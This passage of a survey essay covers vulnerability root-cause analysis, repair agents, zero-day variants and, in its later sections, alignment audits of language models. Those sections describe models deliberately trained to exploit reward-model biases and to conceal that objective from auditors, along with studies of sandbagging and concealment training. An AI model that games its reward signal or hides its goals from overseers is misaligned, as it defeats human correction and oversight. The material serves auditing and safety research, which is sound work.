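with one factor for each family.

In an example from the paper, a program uses memory that it has already freed. The function `do_close` was active when the program crashed (weight 0.85), when it freed the memory (0.90) and when it reserved the memory (0.65). The last two concern the same block of memory, so they form one family. With α = 0.25, their sum is 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.65 ≈ 1.06, which the cap reduces to 0.95. Combined with the crash evidence, the total is 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925. A function with evidence only from the memory family could never score more than 0.95, so Kumushi gives higher scores to functions that different kinds of evidence point to.

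The agent starts with the source code of the 20 highest-ranked functions, chosen so that they don't all come from the same few files. For the libsndfile bug, Kumushi added the missing check to the function that reads the block size, which had ranked first, ahead of the function that crashed.

### Plausible patches and correct ones

Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the automatic checks, even though it may still be incorrect. Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition than most, requiring a patch to stop the original crash, pass the project's tests, and then survive 12 hours of fuzzing with altered versions of the crashing input. They tried four agents, all running on the same language model (GPT-5.2), on 178 bugs in C and C++ programs.

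| Agent | No working patch | Patch defeated by a variant | Plausible patch | Judged to fix the root cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopRepair | 173 | 1 | 4 | not reviewed |
| PatchAgent | 24 | 26 | 128 | not reviewed |
| Codex | 4 | 21 | 153 | 119 |
| Kumushi | 3 | 23 | 152 | 129 |

LoopRepair did badly mostly because the analysis tool it depends on produced usable output for only five of the bugs. Kumushi and Codex did equally well on the automatic checks.

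Three graduate students with experience in security research then reviewed each plausible patch from these two agents without knowing which agent had written it. They first worked out the root cause of each bug, and used the developers' own patch only as a reference because developers' patches often treat symptoms too.

A patch can stop the replayed attack without fixing the root cause. Codex produced 174 patches that stopped the original crash and passed the project's tests, and the reviewers judged that 119 of them (68%) fixed the root cause. For Kumushi, it was 129 of 175 (74%). A developer who relied on the replay and the existing tests would have accepted all of these patches, though more than a quarter of them either failed against a variant or only treated a symptom.

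The evidence that Kumushi writes better patches than Codex is limited. The difference in root-cause fixes was not statistically significant. Reviewers also directly compared the two agents' patches for the 144 bugs where both had a plausible one. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, a significant difference (p = 0.0065), and called the other 37 ties. But the reviewers had classed only 57 patches as symptom fixes, so in at least 50 of the 107 comparisons with a winner, both patches must have fixed the root cause. In those cases, the reviewers chose the patch that was more precise or contained fewer unrelated changes.

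Kumushi also received written guidelines on what makes a good fix, and Codex did not, so some of Kumushi's advantage could come from the guidelines rather than the evidence about location. Giving Codex the same guidelines would separate the two effects. Kumushi also cost more, averaging $4.02 per bug in model use against $0.86 for Codex, not counting the 12 hours of fuzzing.

The ranking did not help at all with another bug in mruby, which translates a script into numbered instructions before running it. While translating `~(:regex or 1*1)`, mruby replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had already set the destination of a jump. The jump then landed on the last byte of the new instruction, and mruby read that byte as a separate instruction and eventually crashed. Both agents had full access to the code. None of the evidence Kumushi collects connects the crash to the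 translation step, so Kumushi added a check at the crash site. Codex wrote a small program to display the translated instructions, saw that they had shifted by one byte, and repaired the translator.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automated repair so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the final in August 2025, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and patching vulnerabilities in real open-source software, with no human help. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities (DARPA first reported 70, then corrected the figure). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of them and patched 43, which left about a fifth of those found without a successful patch.

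The teams also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs, and supplied 11 patches for them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java and that the teams produced three of them without an input that triggered the flaw, so an attack to replay is evidently not always necessary to write a patch.

The contest's rules made shallow patches risky. The organisers tested each patch against the attacks found by all the teams, so a patch that blocked only the input its own team had discovered could fail against another team's (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers also checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest, so passing the automatic tests was not enough. A successful patch earned up to six points, and a working attack at most two.

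Four of the seven systems had a separate step for finding the root cause, and three of these did so by comparing several attacks on the same flaw. Three systems sometimes wrote patches without any attack. Two of those three had the least accurate patches in the final, with 32% and 23% correct, while most of the others were above 75%. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the errors came from bursts of invalid submissions on a few tasks, so these figures don't show that the missing attacks were the cause. The final scores are also weak evidence of the value of root-cause analysis, because the biggest differences came from systems that crashed or stopped working partway through.

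### More flaws found than fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and around 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities, 75 of which had patches.

These reports gave maintainers more than a black-box exploit would. The model had scanned the source code, and for most of the serious findings, security researchers had reproduced the flaw before anyone reported it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company also includes a possible patch if its tools have produced one. Most of the vulnerabilities still had no fix.

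Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of recorded patches. Many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, some patches had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Later figures are larger but don't show that the backlog has cleared. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 findings of all severities reported to maintainers by 2 November, and 629 patched (about 12%). More than half of the findings went to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, so some may not be real vulnerabilities.

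Critics have published a much lower number. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, with only 15 new fixes since September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). It took its number from Anthropic's ledger, a separate list that reveals the details of each finding only later. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had already noted in September that the ledger showed 202 fixes while the dashboard showed 421. The dashboard's count rose by another 208 between September and November.

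The delay in revealing details may explain part of this gap, though Garrity suspects careless record-keeping. The comparison with 37,966 is misleading because Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to anyone who could fix them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that the public figures leave out any fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products.

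VulnCheck has stronger evidence about the work that reports create. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Among the findings for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Before maintainers can fix a flaw, they have to decide whether it is real and whether an attacker could reach it, and a working attack helps them decide in a way that a line number does not.

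Companies that repair their own code seem to move faster. Anthropic said that customers of its scanning tool had used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It said they were fast largely because they did not have to go through volunteer maintainers. It did not report how many of the patches fixed the root cause.

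## Zero-day exploits that returned after a patch

An incomplete fix does the most damage when attackers are already using the flaw. A *zero-day exploit* is one that attackers use before a patch exists. Once someone discovers it in use, the vendor has to write a patch quickly. The attacker already knows that part of the program well and can start looking for a way around the patch as soon as it comes out.

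Much of the public evidence on such cases comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own.

### What the vendor has to go on

Vendors often learn about a zero-day from someone else. Of the 20 detected in 2019, the vendor got credit for only one, shared with an outside researcher (Stone, 2020). Vendors found more in 2021, 17 of 58, according to Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*.

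At best, the vendor gets a sample of the attack but no explanation of the fault. Three samples of exploits for the browser Internet Explorer were about 500 lines of code each, according to slides by Lecigne (2020), a Google analyst who caught several such exploits. Ivan Fratric of Project Zero needed only about ten lines to trigger the fault behind one of them. Most of the sample served other purposes, such as taking control of the computer afterwards. Sometimes there is no sample, as with the only Android zero-day of 2019, which researchers learned of from documents.

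On the other hand, the vendor has all the source code. If it also has a working attack to replay, it should be able to find the root cause much more easily than an outside tester could.

### Four exploits for one script engine

JScript is an old engine that runs scripts in Internet Explorer. Like mruby, it has a garbage collector, which must track every variable that a script can still reach. If it misses one, it may free the variable's memory too early, and an attacker can then fill that memory with data they choose.

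In January 2018, Fratric discovered that JScript failed to track some variables. He found several examples with a fuzzer, which Project Zero published. Over the next two years, attackers used four vulnerabilities of this kind. Each has a CVE number, its label in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerability | Discovered | What the collector failed to track | What still worked after the patch |
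|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-8653 | December 2018 | The variable `this`, during a check of an object's type | The same trick with a function's `arguments` list |
| CVE-2019-1367 | September 2019 | The `arguments` list, during a sort | The same attack, and a version without the sort |
| CVE-2019-1429 | October 2019 | The `arguments` list, during a sort or a conversion to text | The same trick with named arguments |
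| CVE-2020-0674 | January 2020 | Named arguments, during a sort | A similar trick with a temporary string |

All four attacks rely on a callback, a function that the script supplies and JScript calls in the middle of a built-in operation. For example, when JScript sorts a list, it calls the script's function to compare two items. The attacker's function stores an object where the garbage collector doesn't check, deletes every other reference to it, and starts the collector. The collector frees the object's memory, and the attacker's function then uses the object.

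*CVE-2019-1367* (Stone, Fratric and Lecigne, 2020) does not analyse Microsoft's patches, so readers have to infer what each patch changed from which scripts still worked. The first patch evidently dealt with `this` but not with the `arguments` list, which holds the values that JScript passes to a function. Nine months later, the same attacker was using that list. Stone and colleagues think the attacker probably found it by looking for faults similar to the first.

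The September 2019 patch did not stop the attack that had prompted it. Fratric's short script for triggering the fault still worked afterwards, so rerunning it should have revealed the problem. He also found a variant that starts by converting an object to JSON, a common text format, instead of sorting a list. Both operations make JScript call the attacker's function.

Microsoft fixed both in November. But a script can also refer to a function's arguments by name, and the collector did not track the names. The January 2020 exploit replaced `arguments[0]` with a named argument but otherwise triggered the fault the same way. Stone (2020) describes it in *CVE-2020-0674* as almost exactly the same vulnerability. In April, Microsoft patched another vulnerability, in which the collector missed a temporary string while JScript was joining two pieces of text. Microsoft first listed this one as exploited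 but withdrew the claim the next day.

Whether Microsoft missed the root cause depends on what counts as the root cause. If each untracked variable is a separate fault, Microsoft did eventually fix each one but failed to look for similar faults. If a fix has to stop the failure on every path, the root cause is how JScript tracks variables in general. Stone and colleagues think a complete fix would probably mean rewriting the garbage collector, which is a lot of work for an obsolete engine. They also suggest removing JScript and Internet Explorer from the default setup of Windows.

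### Patches that close only the demonstrated route

Stone (2022) describes two less ambiguous cases, in which the vendor blocked the path that the known exploit took through the code but did not fix the underlying fault.

One such bug is in win32k, the part of the Windows kernel that manages windows on the screen. A program can ask for extra memory to go with a window, and win32k then calls back to the program to allocate it. A field in the window's record holds the location of this memory, either as an ordinary address or as an offset from the start of the kernel's own memory area, and a flag records which.

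During the callback, the attacker's program makes the kernel set the flag to "offset". Then win32k stores an ordinary address in the field without resetting the flag. The kernel later treats the address as an offset and reads or writes memory far outside the intended block. Microsoft patched this flaw (CVE-2021-1732) in 2021. In January 2022, attackers were triggering the same fault by another path (CVE-2022-21882). Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also concluded that the 2021 patch was not enough to prevent the new attack.

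The other case is in Chromium, the open-source browser that Google's Chrome is based on. When a script sets a property of certain objects, Chromium runs an *interceptor*, code that handles the property specially. An interceptor can have side effects, and Chromium's script engine did not account for them, which led to type confusion.

The function that sets properties contains an if/else. According to Project Zero's *CVE-2022-1096*, the 2021 patch fixed only one branch, and the 2022 exploit used the other. Google then fixed this function, but a second function had the same fault. Packet Storm's *Chrome*, a copy of the bug report, explains that an attacker could make the exploit work again with one small replacement. Google needed another patch to prevent this.

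In both cases, the developers treated the exploit as if it described the fault, much as the repair agents did when they silenced a crash.

A patch can also add a check to the right function but a few lines too late. FreeType, a library that draws fonts, can load images embedded in a font. In 2014, Project Zero reported that FreeType sometimes reserved too little memory for these images, and the developers added a check that rejects images more than 32,767 pixels wide or high. But before the check, FreeType had already shortened the width from 32 bits to 16, which keeps only the remainder after division by 65,536. For an image 65,546 pixels wide, the remainder was 10, so the image passed the check. FreeType then reserved memory for rows of 10 pixels and copied in rows of 65,546.

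Attackers were exploiting this vulnerability in 2020. The new patch moved the check to before the conversion. Stone points out in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-the-Wild in 2020* that putting the check there in 2014 would have prevented both vulnerabilities.

### How many zero-days are variants

Stone and her colleagues at Google counted how many of the zero-days detected in use were variants of vulnerabilities that were already public.

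| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The full-year count comes from Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). Eight of those 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had already used as zero-days in 2020 or 2021.

It appears to be the last count of how many zero-days were variants. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reports 97 zero-days for that year, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, but neither gives the number of variants. Google also draws on more data now. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) puts the 2022 total at 62 instead of 41. Nobody has published how many of the additional 21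 were variants, so the share found among the original 41 can't simply be applied to the newer totals.

In November 2023, Microsoft patched a flaw that let attackers bypass SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns about suspicious files. ZDI, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers, calls that patch "quite narrow". By December, a group of attackers was using another SmartScreen bypass against financial traders.

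The 2022 figure of 41% is the share of detected zero-days that resemble an earlier flaw, not the share of patches that fail. Calculating the failure rate would require dividing by the number of vulnerabilities that vendors patched. If vendors had patched 2,000 flaws and 17 had come back, fewer than 1% of the patches would have failed in this way. Even a low failure rate could matter a great deal, though, because attackers choose the patches that are easiest to get around.

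The counts also include only detected exploits. Stone has suggested that researchers may keep seeing familiar kinds of flaws because those are the ones they know how to detect. If so, the true share of variants is lower. Google suspects that some combination of four possible reasons explains the rise since 2020: defenders may have become better at recognizing variants or at catching exploits that use them, attackers may be using more of them, or patches may have become less complete.

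"Variant" is also a broad category here. Besides missed root causes, the 17 include faults of the same kind elsewhere in the code and at least two cases in which the original patch worked but a later change undid it. One of the six variants from 2020 was a flaw in Apple's font code that resembled one Microsoft had fixed five years earlier. Both companies had started from the same Adobe code more than 20 years before. Stone doubts that anyone should have expected Apple to pick up Microsoft's fix, so the case is weak evidence of how well Apple repairs its own faults.

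### Why access to the code was not enough

Even with these reservations, the individual cases show that vendors with full access to the code sometimes release incomplete patches. In the JScript case, Project Zero had less access than the vendor and worked with the compiled library, but it found what the vendor had missed, apparently because its researchers had the time and the intention to look.

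Stone's reviews do not include the vendors' own explanations, so the reasons for the incomplete patches are partly guesswork. Time pressure is an obvious possibility, and Stone accepts that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw completely. Time pressure may explain the first patch for a flaw in splwow64, the Windows component that lets older programs print. Attackers could send it a message containing memory addresses of their choice, and it would copy data to and from those addresses. Microsoft's patch of June 2020 replaced the addresses with offsets, but attackers could misuse those too. Project Zero reported this in September with a working attack. Four months later, Microsoft released a patch that checks whether all the copying stays inside the message. The second patch took longer and was better, but one case can't show that the extra time was the reason.

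Developers may also worry, with good reason, that a fix will break something else. Chrome's script engine predicts what type of value a loop counter will have, and its integer type includes plus and minus infinity. Adding the two gives "not a number", which is not in that type. A patch in November 2019 checked for this using the counter's starting value and its increment, but a script can change the increment while the loop is running. Google's next, more cautious patch stopped the engine from making the prediction whenever the increment might be infinite, but it also introduced a new vulnerability.

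Neither explanation fits Chrome's media code for Android very well. In August 2019, a researcher reported that Chrome could keep using part of a decryption module after freeing it. Someone wrote in Google's record of the bug that this code needed a closer look, and the point came up again after a similar report in September. In April 2020, seven months after that second report, Google learned of an exploit for essentially the same fault. The developers had the code, had been warned and had time to search it, so the most likely explanation is that nobody made the search a priority.

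### Project Zero's remedy

Project Zero calls a patch *correct* if it completely stops exploitation of the vulnerability, and *comprehensive* if it is applied everywhere the same fix is needed. Microsoft's September 2019 patch for JScript was not correct. The November patch stopped the known attacks but was not comprehensive.

To get patches that are both, Stone recommends starting with a root-cause analysis, which establishes what the fault is and, ideally, how it got into the code. The next step is *variant analysis*, a search for similar faults in the rest of the program. The proposed patch should then be compared with the root cause, not just with the exploit. She also encourages vendors to show the patch to whoever reported the flaw before releasing it. Google's researchers found the hole in the September 2019 JScript patch within about a month, and might have found it before release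 if they had seen the patch earlier.

Stone and colleagues searched for variants in JScript by hand, trying to free a function's arguments during every callback they knew of. They also ran a fuzzer on a copy of JScript modified to never reuse freed memory and to crash as soon as a script used a freed variable. These changes made the bugs easier to detect, because using freed memory does not always have a visible effect.

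The search found the JSON variant but apparently not the one with named arguments, which attackers were using by January. Fratric's original fuzzer also couldn't find the first of the four vulnerabilities, because it didn't support the features the attack needed. Variant analysis makes a repair more complete, but failing to find more variants is weak evidence that none remain.

Some returns are much easier to prevent. The developers of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022. A test that replays the old attack before every release could have caught the mistake, and it can be entirely black-box.

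Stone estimated that better patches and tests of this kind could have prevented at least half of the zero-days detected in the first half of 2022. This is her judgement from reading the cases. Attackers who lost one exploit might have found a different flaw, but they would have had to do more work, which is Project Zero's goal.

She also recommends studying the technique that turns a fault into control of the computer. All four JScript exploits used the same one, so blocking it would have made each harder to build, even without a complete list of untracked variables. Chrome has since introduced a defence called MiraclePtr, which makes freed memory harder to exploit wherever the fault is. In 2023, researchers detected eight zero-days against Chrome, and for the first time since Google began seeing such attacks, none used freed memory, though eight is a small number. Such a defence leaves the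 faults in the code, but it can also protect against faults that nobody has found yet.

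## An auditing contest over a language model with a hidden objective

A vendor that receives one exploit has to work out what caused it and where else the same cause could do damage. An AI developer has the same task when a model does something odd, such as adding chocolate to a sushi recipe. An *alignment audit* investigates whether an AI model has undesired objectives or hidden behaviours, and is meant to answer both questions. Such audits are hard to evaluate because nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real model.

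Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) avoided this problem by planting a fault. Researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to find it.

### A model trained to please its grader

Developers train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, a second AI model meant to score the chatbot's answers as people would. The training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

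The researchers made up 52 errors of this kind, which they called biases. In one, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even for an omelette. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes another, in which reward models prefer Python variable names in `camelCase`, although Python programmers normally write `snake_case`.

The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented all 52 biases as fact, and also trained it to exploit 47 of them. With only this training, the model readily admitted that it was seeking a high score, which would have made the audit too easy. So they trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

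The other five biases tested whether Haiku had learned more than 47 separate habits. Chocolate and variable names are connected only by the claim that reward models like both, so a model that had learned only separate habits would have no reason to show the other five biases. Haiku exploited them, as well as new biases introduced only during testing. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly.

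That tendency is the root cause the teams had to find. A developer who only trained the model to leave chocolate out of recipes would fix one of 52 behaviors.

### One odd behaviour and four teams

The teams first investigated the model freely. The researchers then gave them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause. The second request is close to the variant analysis that Project Zero recommends. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list all the biases.

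Auditors who chatted with the model got many odd answers but no good explanation. When asked about the chocolate in the sushi, the model said vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. Auditors also asked the model to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also tried *prefilling*, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. They made these words look like private notes about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

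Three teams succeeded, all because they found documents about the biases in their sample of the training data. These documents made up a very small part of the sample. A team that found them could read the list of biases there, or ask the model for all the information it could give about reward-model biases. The model had learned to conceal its objective, but it evidently still disclosed information about the biases when asked. The same question might have worked for the fourth team too, but that team would first have had to think of reward models.

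Anthropic mentions only that the fourth team had no access to the training data. VentureBeat, which interviewed two of the researchers, reports that this team could use the model only through an API, while the other three had both the weights and the data. One reader's online notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* are a weak source, but they match these accounts. According to the notes, only the first two teams could use sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting activations.

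| Team | Weights | Sample of training data | Sparse autoencoders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both succeeded; in one, a single researcher found the decisive documents in 90 minutes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Succeeded |
| 4 | No | No | No | Failed |

The winning teams therefore had white-box and outside-the-box access, and the losing team had only black-box access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the result largely to access to the training data. That may be right, but this comparison can't establish it, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, and no team had just one of them. Since only one team was limited to black-box access, a difference in skill could also explain the result.

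Other evidence does suggest that the data mattered more than the weights. The third team won without sparse autoencoders, and the winning teams all relied on the same documents. A team with the data and an API could probably have found those documents too, since searching the data doesn't require the model's weights. It is much less clear how far a team with only the weights would have got.

The data was unusually helpful in this contest, though. Anthropic warns that auditors of a real model can't expect a small set of documents to explain everything that is wrong with it. If a model learned to exploit its reward model by trial and error during training, there might be no document describing the fault for a search to find.

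### Finding the documents with a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time is rarely informative. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, simpler network that represents the model's activations as a combination of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons.

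In a common version, x is the list of numbers that the model computes at one point in a text. The autoencoder calculates how strongly each feature is active,

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then uses these strengths to rebuild the original numbers:

x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following sum as small as possible, on average over many texts:

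‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is one feature's activation pattern, so researchers can switch a feature off by multiplying its pattern by the feature's strength and subtracting the result from x.

This procedure doesn't name the features, so researchers work out what each one stands for by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The fastest team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of them was most active on the documents about reward-model biases. The autoencoder therefore worked partly as an index to the training data, and might have been much less useful to a team without that data.

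### Would an ordinary search have done as well?

The researchers were astonished at first, because they seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. But the team's sentence and the decisive documents are both about AI systems that misbehave, so a search engine might have matched them too. They checked this with semantic search, which represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers and ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. Given the same sentence, it found the documents equally well without using the audited model.

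Anthropic argues that sparse autoencoders can still do something that search can't. Suppose an auditor has only a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching with it finds other recipes, but the features active while the model writes it include some for reward-model biases as well as cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate. BENZENE similarly changed a value in a running program to see whether the crash depended on it.

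This example is a better argument for white-box access than the 90-minute search, because an auditor with one odd recipe is in much the same position as a developer with one exploit. However, the researchers already knew the answer when they tried it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), about a similar contest with models that deliberately underperform, warns that success with such knowledge is not strong evidence that a technique would have worked without it. The researchers had also trained their autoencoder on the planted documents, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), and an auditor without the training data could not do that.

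Anthropic concluded that its work did not yet show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues later looked for unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted and tested explanations of them by editing the prompt (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026). AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted the outcomes of these tests no better than agents that only read the conversation. Editing a prompt is a black-box method, so auditors can test some explanations without access to the model's internals.

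### Repeating the contest with AI agents

Human auditors can't repeat a contest once they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* acknowledges the same limit in its own contest, which had only one team of auditors, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a method succeeds.

In another Anthropic project later in 2025, AI agents investigated the same model. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, analyse the training data and use interpretability tools solved the contest 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

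Both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. This is some evidence that the two are not interchangeable, and it rests on many more attempts than the human contest. But the researchers had also developed the agents on this contest, so the success rates may be too optimistic for other models. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, which means that a tool that helps them may not help a human auditor to the same degree. (AuditBench, a later benchmark of 56 altered models, allows a broader comparison of tools.)

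### What held up in the replication

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, whose weights are public, using the same documents about the 52 biases. They replaced the second stage of training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the better one. They treated an answer as better if it exploited more of the biases that applied to it.

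The new model also exploited the held-out biases. A version that only learned to imitate the high-scoring answers exploited them less than it had before that training, so the result depended on the training method. Before the last stage of training, an AI interrogator could get the model to talk about reward-model biases. Afterwards, the interrogator almost never succeeded, even when it knew what the model was hiding or could write the start of the model's answers.

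Another test was less convincing. Sheshadri and colleagues showed each model a news article that attributed a new preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model whose objective is about reward models should follow the preference more often in the first case. Training widened this gap by 11 percentage points in Haiku. In Llama, the increase was small and within the range of uncertainty, so the evidence that Llama has one general objective is weaker.

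Two black-box techniques that had worked on Haiku failed on Llama. The first makes the model also write the user's side of the conversation. Samuel Marks, a lead author of the original study, told VentureBeat that the model no longer tries to hide its objective when it plays the user. The second has the model continue a text about an assistant that puts chocolate in recipes, which breaks off just before it gives the root cause. On Haiku, 1.2% of samples from the first technique and 11.4% from the second gave away information about reward-model biases. On Llama, both rates were close to zero. Even on Haiku, a tester using the second technique would still have had to pick out the hint from the other explanations.

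Sheshadri and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder made for ordinary Llama, which had never processed the planted documents. They found a feature that was active when the model showed several of the planted biases: quoting a country's population in parentheses, using needless decimals, recommending films and encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the documents about these biases. The behaviours look unrelated from outside, so a shared feature is a useful clue to a common cause.

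An auditor might still have misread the feature, because in ordinary Llama it responds mostly to texts about chemistry and technology and only partly to texts about AI. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a contest with their model, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

### Getting the model to report its objective

Because the replicated model's weights were public, other researchers could attach trained components to it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of Llama to show known behaviours, then trained one add-on that makes each copy describe what it had learned. They attached this add-on to the replicated model and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the add-on. None of the answers mentioned the goal of getting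 high scores from reward models, so a team with only these answers would have known some of the biases but not the objective behind them.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used an add-on that stays off while the model answers, then turns on to review the answer. They tested it on a set of answers, half of which exploited a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
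|---|---|---|
| The replicated model, without the add-on | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama, reading the answers from outside | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The replicated model, with the best add-on | 96.6% | 4.7% |

Ordinary Llama flagged nearly half of the biased answers as flawed, although it had no information about the invented biases. The add-on flagged far more, and its written reviews often named the bias responsible. However, Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported results from the best of two to four wordings of the review request.

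The add-on may be able to do this without any information about the model's motives. The planted documents taught the model that reward models give higher scores to answers with population figures in parentheses, so the model with the add-on could recognise such a figure in an answer and repeat the documents' explanation. If so, the method might work less well on a model that was not trained on documents describing its fault.

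It is also unclear whether the replicated model is hiding its objective. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours to this model and to ordinary Llama, and found that both report on themselves unreliably, so the replicated model may be unable to identify its objective. Before the concealment training, however, it did attribute its odd habits to biases in reward models, although it could have been repeating the documents. In either case, an auditor can't treat the model's denial as evidence that it has no such objective.

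## AuditBench: comparing inside and outside tools on 56 altered models

The auditing contest covered only one model, whose training data happened to include documents that explained the fault. A fair comparison of auditing tools needs many altered models, and an auditor that can start each investigation without remembering the last. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, provide 56 such models and an AI agent that audits them with different tools. (Sheshadri also led the replication of the contest model.)

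### Fourteen behaviours, four versions of each

All 56 models are altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model expresses scepticism about regulating AI when a conversation turns to specific legislation, and another gives only positive feedback to users who say they are Anthropic researchers.

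The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version of Llama on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, a method similar to the one in the contest.

At this stage, many models still confessed when asked. According to the March 2026 announcement by Sheshadri and colleagues, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. The researchers therefore used two methods to train every model not to confess. The first taught the model to imitate conversations from which an AI editor had removed the confessions. The second, KTO, also penalised the original confessions and produced models that confessed less. Combining the fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds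 of concealment training gives 56 models.

Some answers from the first batch of KTO models ran on into an invented reply from the user, a fault that nobody had planted. The researchers scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found the fault in 2,240, all but five of them from KTO models. They then checked the KTO training data and found that, in 11.2% of the examples on average, the text to imitate was a user's message instead of the model's. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of answers with an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6% in the worst-affected model, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

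This is a small but complete example of tracing a failure in an AI system to its cause. It required the training data and a set of models that differed in known ways, but no tool for reading activations. The researchers repeated all their experiments on the corrected models, so some numbers differ slightly from those in the announcement.

### How the agent investigates

The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It is told that the model it is testing has a planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour is. By default, it can write that model's standing instructions, send it messages and continue a conversation. The agent's own instructions are to keep several hypotheses open and to test each one by changing one detail of a prompt at a time.

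After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent narrows its list of suspected behaviours to at most ten. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares these guesses with a description of the planted behaviour. The audit succeeds if at least one guess identifies the core of the behaviour, and vague guesses don't count.

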